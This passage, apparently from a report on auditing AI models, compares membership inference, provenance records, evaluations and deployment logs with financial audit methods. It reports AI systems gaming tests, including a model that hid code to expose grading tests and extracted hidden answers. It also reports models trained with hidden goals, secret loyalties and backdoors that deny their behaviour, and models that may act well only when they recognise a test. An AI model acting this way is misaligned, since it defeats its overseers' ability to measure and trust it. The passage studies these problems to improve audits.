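A few developers publish the training data itself, including the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that makes the OLMo models. Anyone can then search the data for a given text. The institute's OLMoTrace tool searches an index of the training data for word sequences from a model's answer and returns the longest exact matches, along with the documents that contain them.

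A match of any length between a model's answer and a training document is good evidence that the text was in the data, but much weaker evidence that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same fact from many other pages. A model can also restate a document in new words, which an exact search would miss.

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so researchers have tried to infer what it contains. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, and membership inference uses those probabilities to guess whether a given text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a guess cannot serve as proof without knowing how often the test wrongly flags text the model did not train on. Finding that rate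 requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, and nobody outside the company can train that model.

The usual substitutes do not solve the problem. An investigator could run the test on articles published after the model's training ended, but those articles cover different events, so the test may just be detecting the difference in subject. She could instead compare a published article with an unpublished draft, but other sites quote and summarize published articles, so the model may know the content without having trained on the article itself.

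Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made the missing comparison between a model trained on particular documents and one trained without them. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and swapped in one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The model trained without those documents came from the Allen Institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data.

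Even with this ideal comparison, which no real investigator would have, the main test caught only 3.8 per cent of the documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. If an investigator tested 1,000 texts, of which a developer had used 100, she would correctly identify about 4 and wrongly flag 9. The best variant, with a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31.4 per cent, so she would correctly identify about 31 and still wrongly flag 9. Methods without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

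Similar documents are much of the reason it is hard to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. After the run, the model was better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had held back, because it had trained on other papers like them. This general gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already shown that tests often flag examples that only resemble training data, and that a developer accused on such evidence could use those errors to discredit the auditor.

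A developer who expects an audit can weaken a membership inference test further by training on paraphrases. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the originals but changed the wording. The nine tests they tried lost much of their accuracy, though some signal remained in certain settings. They conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own for copyright audits.

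Membership inference works better on collections and repeated texts. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a group of documents. When the researchers inserted the same scientific paper several times, the test began to catch most such papers at between four and eight copies. A publisher with thousands of articles may therefore have a reasonable statistical case, although the author of one essay has none. The publisher would still need comparable articles that the model had not seen and a closely matched comparison model.

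Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem of the missing comparison. One is a canary, a random string that the owner adds to a text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper gives each article a random nine-digit number. An investigator later asks the model how probable it finds every possible number and ranks them. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely to come near the top than any other, so the chance that it ranks among the first k is at most

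k ÷ 1,000,000,000

An owner who plants a canary knows its rate of false accusation because she drew the number herself, and she needs no information about the developer's data. The other two methods are watermarks, which are statistical patterns an owner hides in the text, and extraction, in which an investigator gets the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Canaries and watermarks only help an owner who planted them before a crawler collected the text. Extraction needs no preparation, but it works only if the model memorized the text.

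Courts may not need technical analysis of a model if they can get the developer's own files. Ertan and colleagues note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any such analysis. A financial auditor would look for similar evidence, but it is available only if the developer kept the documents and hands them over.

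### Showing that a model did not train on a text

To confirm that a developer did not use a text, an auditor needs a complete record of the training data, because the claim covers every item in it. A negative membership test cannot replace that record; the main test on OLMo missed 96 per cent of the documents that the model had seen once. The EU summary cannot replace it either, since a domain missing from the summary could rank below the top 10 per cent.

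Banaei and colleagues had to establish that the model had not already seen the documents in their experiment, since earlier exposure would have spoiled the comparison. They searched all 13 components of the published training data (8.3 tebibytes) for any run of at least 40 words that also appeared in a candidate document, and removed 156 candidates. The search could still have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

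An auditor can hope to establish little more from provenance records than that no long passage of a book appears in the listed data. She can't establish that the model learned nothing from the book, because reviews, summaries and text generated by another model may have included its content. She also has to verify that the list is complete and that the model was trained on the listed data, using the checks described for training logs, which have the same limits here.

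### From the data to hidden behavior

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether auditors could discover an undesirable goal trained into a model (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model tried to do whatever it believed the reward model would rate highly, even when the rating was a mistake.

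Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that had its weights and training data all found the goal. They searched the data, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

The result suggests that access to a developer's records makes a large difference, but it can't show how much of that difference came from the data, because the same three teams also had the weights. It also comes from a single model with a single goal.

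Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger, automated version. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

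The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different opening lines, which the model under audit then continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less, and some made the results worse. These results don't necessarily contradict the 2025 experiment, where the team with only queries failed, because one team's failure on one model is weak evidence about queries in general. The agents had no access to the training data, so their results do not measure its value.

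The agent's success depended strongly on how the models were trained. Some learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 showed the behavior, and they adopted it when told that they were PRISM-4. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the second group, but was barely better than ordinary conversation on the hardest models in the first.

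An auditor with the training data could have read those invented documents. But she would have had to realize that reports about a model's behavior can cause that behavior, which is not obvious from a provenance record, even one that accurately describes the documents as "synthetic evaluation reports".

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor examined medical models with planted biases. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often, and it did better when a model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that planted behaviors may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in normal training, a doubt that applies to all of this work.

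### Reading the data for leads

Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured what an auditor gains from the data alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained models to encourage violence or sabotage in favor of a particular politician when a user already held extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know which politician was involved failed to get the models to reveal the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques.

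Lamerton and Roger then had an AI model read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 with the highest rating were planted. The count was 3 of 5 when one in sixteen was planted, and 1 of 3 when one in thirty-two was. In every case, a reader who followed up on the highest-rated conversations would have found the problem.

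These samples are small, and the planted share was high. If one conversation in eight is planted, a random 100 should contain about 12 planted ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Real attacks could plant a much smaller share. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. If a dataset of 100 million documents contained those 250, a random sample of 100 would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them, so an auditor would need software that reads the whole dataset. An attacker may also be able to write training data that transmits the behavior even though each item looks harmless. Any such audit also assumes that the developer hands over the data actually used to train the model.

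The same experiment shows why an auditor cannot infer the strength of a behavior from the amount of data behind it. Lamerton and Roger reduced the planted conversations from 12.5 to 3.125 per cent of the data, while keeping the number of times the model saw planted examples about the same. The loyalty appeared in 61.5 per cent of suitable test conversations at the highest share and 55.5 per cent at the lowest, a difference within the margin of error. A much simpler backdoor, a fixed phrase that triggered a fixed reply, needed fewer than 1,000 examples to work every time, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000.

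Even a complete provenance record supports claims only about inputs, such as "we licensed these books" or "we did not train on customers' conversations". For behavior it offers leads. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows the training data can aim her tests better. In the loyalty experiment, knowing only the politician's name helped little. Direct questioning with that lead exposed the loyalty in at most 17 per cent of attempts, and in at most about 3 per cent for the models with diluted data. But those diluted models showed the loyalty in more than half of new conversations that matched the planted situation. An auditor who modeled her tests on the flagged conversations, instead of asking the model about its loyalties, would probably have seen the behavior.

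## Evaluation records and sampling without a known population

An auditor who finds a worrying conversation in the training data still has to run the model to see what it does. Developers and outside testers do this in evaluations, where they give a model a set of prompts or tasks and score its responses. The records include the prompts, a transcript of each response, the scoring rules, the scores, and the model version. A careful tester also saves the settings and the software that ran the model, because both can change the responses.

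Evaluation records come closer to what a user wants to know than training logs and provenance records do, because they describe a model's behavior rather than how a developer made it. But the behavior they describe is a response to a tester, in a situation the tester arranged.

### Test transactions

Financial auditors sometimes create records of this kind too. An auditor of the repair company could enter an invoice for an invented customer, with no signed job sheet behind it, to see whether the billing software rejects it. The result is good evidence about the software, and she can rely on it because she produced it herself. But the invented invoice is not one of the year's sales, so even a thousand such tests would not show whether the reported 900,000 is right.

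The prompts in an evaluation are test transactions in this sense. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article on auditing AI systems whose workings auditors can't inspect, uses an invented lender as an example. The auditor reruns old loan applications through the lender's system and checks that the scores match the originals. She also compares approval rates for men and women and tests how the system responds to unusual or hostile inputs.

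A lender has a file of everyone who applied, so an auditor can sample old applications from it and draw a conclusion about all the applicants. She makes up the hostile inputs herself, and nobody has a list of all the ones she could have tried. Most evaluations of general-purpose assistants use prompts that testers wrote or collected, so they also lack a complete list to sample from.

One advantage of test transactions over the books is that they can cover situations that have not yet arisen, such as a request for help with a new kind of fraud, so evaluations can supply evidence for claims about tendencies. The evidence applies only to what the tester tested, which is often less than the product. A company that builds a customer-service assistant, for example, surrounds the model with instructions, filters and connections to other software. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only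 as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system.

### Sampling from a list

Monetary-unit sampling, a common method in financial audits, shows how much an auditor gains from a list. Consider a company with receivables of 10,000,000, itemized by customer. The auditor can tolerate an overstatement of up to 300,000 and accepts a 5 per cent risk of missing a larger one. If she expects to find no errors, the standard factor for that risk is 3. Dividing the tolerable error by the factor gives her a sampling interval of 100,000, and

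10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 items

to examine.

She then treats the balance as a row of 10,000,000 single units of money. She picks a random starting point between 1 and 100,000, say 37,000, and examines whichever customer's balance contains that unit. She does the same for units 137,000, 237,000 and so on. A customer who owes 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, and a customer who owes 100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

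If all 100 balances are correct, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the company has not overstated its receivables by more than 3 × 100,000 = 300,000. The factor is 3 because, if 300,000 of the 10,000,000 units (3 per cent) were false, the chance that 100 random picks would all miss them would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, just under 5 per cent.

If she finds that a customer listed at 2,000 owes only 1,000, that balance is overstated by 50 per cent. She projects the same percentage onto the whole interval of 100,000, which gives a likely overstatement of 50,000. With the usual allowance for chance, the upper limit rises from 300,000 to 387,500. That is more than she can tolerate, so she has to test further or ask the company to investigate.

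Audit sampling depends on a list of the population. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out sampling methods for audits of EU regional, social and other funds, has the auditor establish the population before drawing a sample. The population is the expenditure claimed for a given accounting year, excluding items of zero or less. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected.

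### Sampling prompts

Suppose a tester gives an assistant 3,000 prompts that ask for help with fraud, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be just under 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the assistant fails on no more than about 0.1 per cent of prompts drawn in the same way. In general, if n prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ n. The receivables test uses the same factor of 3.

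Auditors use this bound when they check whether employees followed a procedure, such as getting a signature before making a payment. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accounting profession's sampling guide, gives an upper limit on the deviation rate of 1.0 per cent when 300 items show no deviations and 1.6 per cent when they show one.

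The bound of 0.1 per cent is less reassuring for a system with many users. If people send 100 million such requests a day, there could still be up to 100,000 failures a day. To bound the number at one a day, the tester would need about 300 million prompts without a failure.

The table assumes a large population, but the auditor does not need to know its exact size. A clean sample of 3,000 gives nearly the same bound whether users send 10 million requests or 10 billion. However, she does need to draw prompts at random from those requests, which she cannot do without a list of them.

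If real requests differ from the test prompts, the bound does not apply to them. If one fraud request in 1,000 were in a language the testers left out, and the assistant always helped with those, it would fail 100,000 times a day. No number of clean tests in the other languages would reveal this.

If the tester knows that no kind of request is more than five times as common in real use as in the test, she can set a weaker upper bound on the failure rate in use of five times the rate for test prompts, or 0.5 per cent here. But to know that, she needs a record of what users ask.

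The two kinds of sampling depend on different assumptions.

| | Sampling receivables | Sampling a model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the sample | A list that adds up to the reported balance | Prompts that testers wrote or collected |
| Chance of selection | Equal for every listed unit of money | Known only if the tester drew the prompts at random from a defined set |
| Size of an error | At most the recorded amount | No recorded amount, so each failure counts as one |
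| Detecting an error | The customer's own record disagrees | The scoring rule has to catch it |
| Change after the test | The balance at a past date stays the same | The developer can change the model, its instructions or its filters |

Testers often break the assumption of random selection without noticing, because they produce prompts by varying a few templates. If 3,000 prompts are 100 variations on each of 30 templates, and the assistant treats all the variations on a template alike, the tester has in effect run 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

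Accounting for the size of an error is harder. Monetary-unit sampling focuses an audit on the largest balances, where an error would do the most damage. A tester has no such amount to sort prompts by, because she can't tell how harmful a response is until the model produces it. Unless someone devises a severity scale, a rude reply and working instructions for a poison each count as one failure.

Scoring software can also miss failures. If it misses half of them, 3,000 clean scores bound the true failure rate at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. A larger sample does not reduce this risk. The PCAOB calls it nonsampling risk and notes in its standard that an auditor can examine every item and still overlook an error.

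### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose a general form for audits that have no ledger. They start from black-box access, where the auditor can send the system any input and see the output but can't look inside. They consider this the minimum for a meaningful audit because the same training data or method can produce models that behave differently. An output that the auditor obtains herself definitely comes from the system under audit.

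The auditor writes the requirement as a function g of the system f, arranged so that the system complies if

g(f) ≤ 0

For the assistant, g(f) could be its failure rate on fraud prompts minus 0.1 per cent. For a hiring tool, it could be the gap between its selection rates for men and women, minus the largest gap a regulator will accept.

She then chooses a null hypothesis, which she will presume true unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. She needs such evidence to report a violation if she presumes that the system complies, and to pass the developer if she presumes that it does not. The null hypothesis therefore determines who carries the burden of proof, as a legal presumption does.

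The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. With the 3,000 fraud prompts and a limit of 0.1 per cent, a system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average. At a 5 per cent risk of error, an auditor who presumes compliance needs at least seven failures to reject it, while one who presumes noncompliance can reject it only if there are no failures. An assistant with four failures therefore passes under the first presumption but not under the second.

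Cen and Alur illustrate this with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify what auditors should presume about a tool. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, an employer has an incentive to provide as little data as possible, because too little data can never overturn the presumption. Statistical significance can justify rejecting a presumption of fairness, but it can never confirm one.

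A test of this kind has four parts: the evidence, a rule for reaching a decision from it, a tolerance for error, and a set of assumptions about how the system produced the evidence, which Cen and Alur call a model. The most important assumption is usually the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of request occurs. Cen and Alur point out that without such assumptions, an auditor can't define her rates of false alarms and missed violations.

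The tester therefore needs access to the system, but no list of past transactions, further cooperation from the developer, or knowledge of how training went. However, she has to assume a mixture of requests, whereas the repair company's auditor can see from the ledger how many large and small sales there were. A developer can dispute her result by disputing that mixture.

Some requirements avoid this difficulty. Cen and Alur's example is a limit on the worst loss a system may cause over a set of inputs. A single response over the limit proves a violation, however rare the input that caused it. Proving compliance is much harder, because the auditor would have to try every input in the set.

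They also suggest choosing each prompt based on earlier responses, which makes an audit more likely to detect a violation. Testers who deliberately try to provoke harmful answers already work this way. But a count of failures from such a search does not give a failure rate for ordinary requests. To estimate one, the tester would have to record the probability of choosing each prompt and correct for it.

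Repeated testing creates another weakness, which Cen and Alur acknowledge. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has about a 5 per cent chance of no failures in a test of 3,000. A developer who runs 20 such tests on fresh prompts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one with no failures, and could show the auditor only that one, which would be accurate but misleading. To prevent this, the developer would need to number every test before running it, much as the repair company numbers its invoices.

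### When the scoring rule decides the result

Unlike accountants, who have rules for when a repair counts as a sale, evaluators are still working out when a completed task counts as a success. Their decision can affect an evaluation's results more than the model's behavior does.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

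METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

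Each method has a reasonable argument behind it. Counting the attempt as a failure seems fair because a model that steals the answer has not completed the task as set. However, the model might have solved the task honestly, in which case the low figure understates its ability. Leaving out the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

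The number of cheating attempts is uncertain because METR counted only those it detected. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. This finding is useful to an auditor, but it would have been lost if METR had kept only the final scores.

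METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test results that OpenAI had shared. It therefore relied partly on the developer's own evidence, which financial auditors usually treat as weaker than evidence they obtain themselves.

### Questions the model has seen and tests it recognizes

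Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. It inflates scores. A model that has memorized 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test and can answer 60 per cent of the others will score 68 per cent.

An auditor usually can't tell by questioning a model whether it was trained on the test questions, because membership tests rarely detect a text that appeared only once in the training data, as the OLMo experiment showed. They may work better for a famous test that many websites have copied. If the developer publishes the training data, the auditor can search it for the questions.

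Testers can solve most of the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private, but only until they use them. After that, a developer could see the prompts in its own system's records and train on them. A model can also sometimes obtain a hidden answer during the test itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Test recognition is a different problem because a model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use could behave well only during the evaluation. METR observed what it called "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not publish how often this occurred, and noticing a test does not prove that a model changes its behavior in response.

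Even so, the possible effect on a zero-failure bound is large. A model might help with 1 per cent of fraud requests but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 per cent of the 3,000 test prompts, the other 300 will probably produce at least one failure, since the chance of none is about 5 per cent. If it recognizes 99 per cent, only 30 prompts remain and the chance of no failures is 74 per cent. After seeing no failures, the tester would report a failure rate of no more than 0.1 per cent for a model whose real rate is ten times higher.

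METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse conduct. By the same reasoning, METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then mean either good behavior or hidden misbehavior, and METR believes that testing before release cannot distinguish the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

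### Keeping enough to repeat a test

To repeat an evaluation, a skeptical reader needs the prompts, the exact model version, the settings, the surrounding software and the scoring rules. Because a model's answers often vary between runs, she should compare failure rates instead of individual responses. If the original test had 12 failures in 3,000 and hers has 17, chance easily explains the difference.

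*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that public information seldom gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. It recommends that auditors use automated, transparent and reproducible procedures wherever feasible. It also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example because the developer has changed the model.

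Some laws require disclosure of part of the record. Under the rules for Local Law 144, an auditor who uses test data instead of data from actual hiring must explain why and describe how she generated or obtained it. Employers can leave out certain periods of historical data but must disclose the omission. According to Cen and Alur, these disclosures go into a public summary, which would not be enough for an outsider to rerun the audit.

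New York State's legislature went further in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version would have required large developers to keep records of their tests for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. But the state amended the Act after the governor signed it, so the June 2025 wording may not match what developers must now keep.

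The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows some of the practical obstacles. METR tested the model through OpenAI's servers, so anyone repeating the tests depends on OpenAI to keep the same version available. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said it had understood the review to be a check for confidential information and had not changed its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

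A tester who publishes her prompts lets others repeat and check her test, but developers can then train on the prompts. A reasonable compromise is to publish a digital fingerprint of the prompts and scoring rules before the test, and to show the originals only to other auditors who agree to keep them secret. Those auditors could then confirm that nobody changed the prompts or rules after seeing the results.

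## Deployment logs and the unlisted uses of a model

A tester who wants her prompts to resemble real use needs a record of what people ask. The provider, the company that runs the model, is well placed to keep one. Its servers receive every prompt and produce every response, whether people type into a chat assistant or a customer's software sends prompts through an API (a connection between programs). A complete log of that traffic would list what the model did on those servers, so it would be closer to a sales ledger than training logs or test results are.

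Providers keep logs mainly to show users their old chats and to detect misuse. Both purposes require much less than an audit does.

### What providers keep

The rules for consumer chats are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The rules for business customers are in OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google's published rules for its cloud platform.

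| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | The chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | A copy, for safety purposes | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer plans | The chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if software flags a violation |
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, to monitor misuse | Usually up to 30 days |
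| Claude API | Prompts and responses | Usually up to 30 days; up to 2 years if software flags a violation |
| Gemini API | Prompts, their context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts that need investigation after software flags them | Up to 90 days |

The log in the last row is the least like a ledger. Google's cloud rules mention logging the suspicious prompt but not the model's answer, and they exempt customers with a master agreement by default. An auditor could use such a log to study suspicious requests, but not to estimate how often the model misbehaves, because the log omits every request the software did not flag.

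Short retention is a problem even when the log covers everything. An auditor who asks on 31 December for the year's API traffic will find about 30 days of it, or 8 per cent. December's customers may not resemble March's, and the model may have changed in between. A provider could solve this by setting aside a random sample every month. If volumes were steady, 250 fraud requests a month would add up to 3,000 over the year, enough for the tester's bound of 0.1 per cent if the model had refused them all.

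Some customers pay for zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. EU data-protection law also pushes companies to log less, since it requires them to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, according to its *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can use zero retention with some of these models for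 a limited time, until Anthropic can offer them a way to hold the data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar plan. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. This is a sensible way to detect misuse without staff reading customers' text, but an auditor who wanted to read a sample of responses would need each customer's permission.

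### Why the list is not closed

The repair company's bookkeeper keeps the original record of a sale even if the customer wants it erased, and she makes any correction in a new entry. Chat users, however, can delete their conversations, and the ones they delete may differ from the ones they keep.

Suppose users had a million chats with a model in March and deleted 50,000 of them. An auditor reads the other 950,000 and finds a harmful answer in 0.1 per cent, or 950. If 2 per cent of the deleted chats also contained one, that adds another 1,000, and the true rate is 0.195 per cent, nearly double the rate she found.

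The remaining logs are also split among several organizations. Customers can reach Claude models through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When they use the most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the retained data stays in that cloud. An auditor who wanted a record of everything a Claude model did in March would therefore have to ask Anthropic, at least three other companies and some of those companies' customers.

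Nobody holds even scattered logs of how a downloadable model is used. Anyone can copy the weights of an OLMo or Pythia model and run it on a private machine, and the developer receives no prompt, response or notice. Download counts don't help much, since one download may serve a single student or a company with a million customers.

Even a full log may not show which system produced an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in a way that made it flatter users excessively, then reversed the change within days. Users saw the same name, GPT-4o, the whole time. OpenAI's API gives some models dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which makes versions easier to tell apart. But weights are only part of the system. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and that Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Two log entries could therefore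 come from the same weights but from products that behave differently.

### Public logs of software versions

A company can keep a trustworthy list of software versions without keeping any conversations. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone.

Before Apple puts a software release on these servers, it adds a digital fingerprint of the release to a public log. A security chip in each server signs a statement of which software the server is running. The user's phone checks that statement against the log and sends its request only if the fingerprint is there. Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can inspect a release and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

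The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change one unnoticed. The usual method combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single value stands for the whole log. Someone who saved last month's value can ask for a short proof that this month's log still contains every old entry in the same order. Proving that a particular release is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints. Outsiders have to compare the values they receive, or the operator could show different logs to different people.

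This list of versions is close to a closed record. If Apple ran an unlisted release, phones would not send it requests, so the omission would be useless as well as detectable. This guarantee depends on Apple's chips and phone software working as described. Meta has described a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp.

Most providers have nothing comparable for their chat assistants, but they could adopt a simpler version by publishing fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters each time any of these changed, and putting the matching identifier in every log entry. An auditor could then sort the chats by version before drawing a sample. Zhao similarly asks that, when an organization claims to be running the agent it documented, the identifiers in the record of each run match the versions in force.

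The version log does not record behavior, however. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to delete a user's request after answering it, so an auditor can learn which software ran in March but not what output it produced.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help its provider and users monitor it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as machinery. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because many people use it.

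For most of these systems, the Act does not specify what counts as an event. It is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to accounting rules about what to record. But the logs must include input only when the search found a match, so an auditor could use them to check for false matches but not to count the wanted people the system missed.

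Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs when the logs are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's API, for example, the API provider may delete its copy after 30 days, so the bank has to record the events itself to still have them in month six.

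The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. A 2026 amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, about logging by AI systems, and their European counterparts on prEN 18229-1, a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies that follow a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. When Zhao reviewed the available guidance in September 2026, standards bodies were still drafting their texts on logging. The documents he could read specify what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

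### Twenty million chats as evidence

Copyright litigation has come closer than any audit to opening a provider's chat logs to outsiders. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought related cases. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT has reproduced their articles in actual use.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". For a few months, deleting a chat no longer erased it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended this duty on 26 September. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to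 about 90 websites that the publishers named.

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute then narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill, a law firm, points out that this sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

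OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample, even with personal details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports its argument that anyone who sued an AI company could then demand tens of millions of conversations without first showing that they were relevant. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found she had weighed users' privacy adequately, given the limited number of chats and the removal of personal details.

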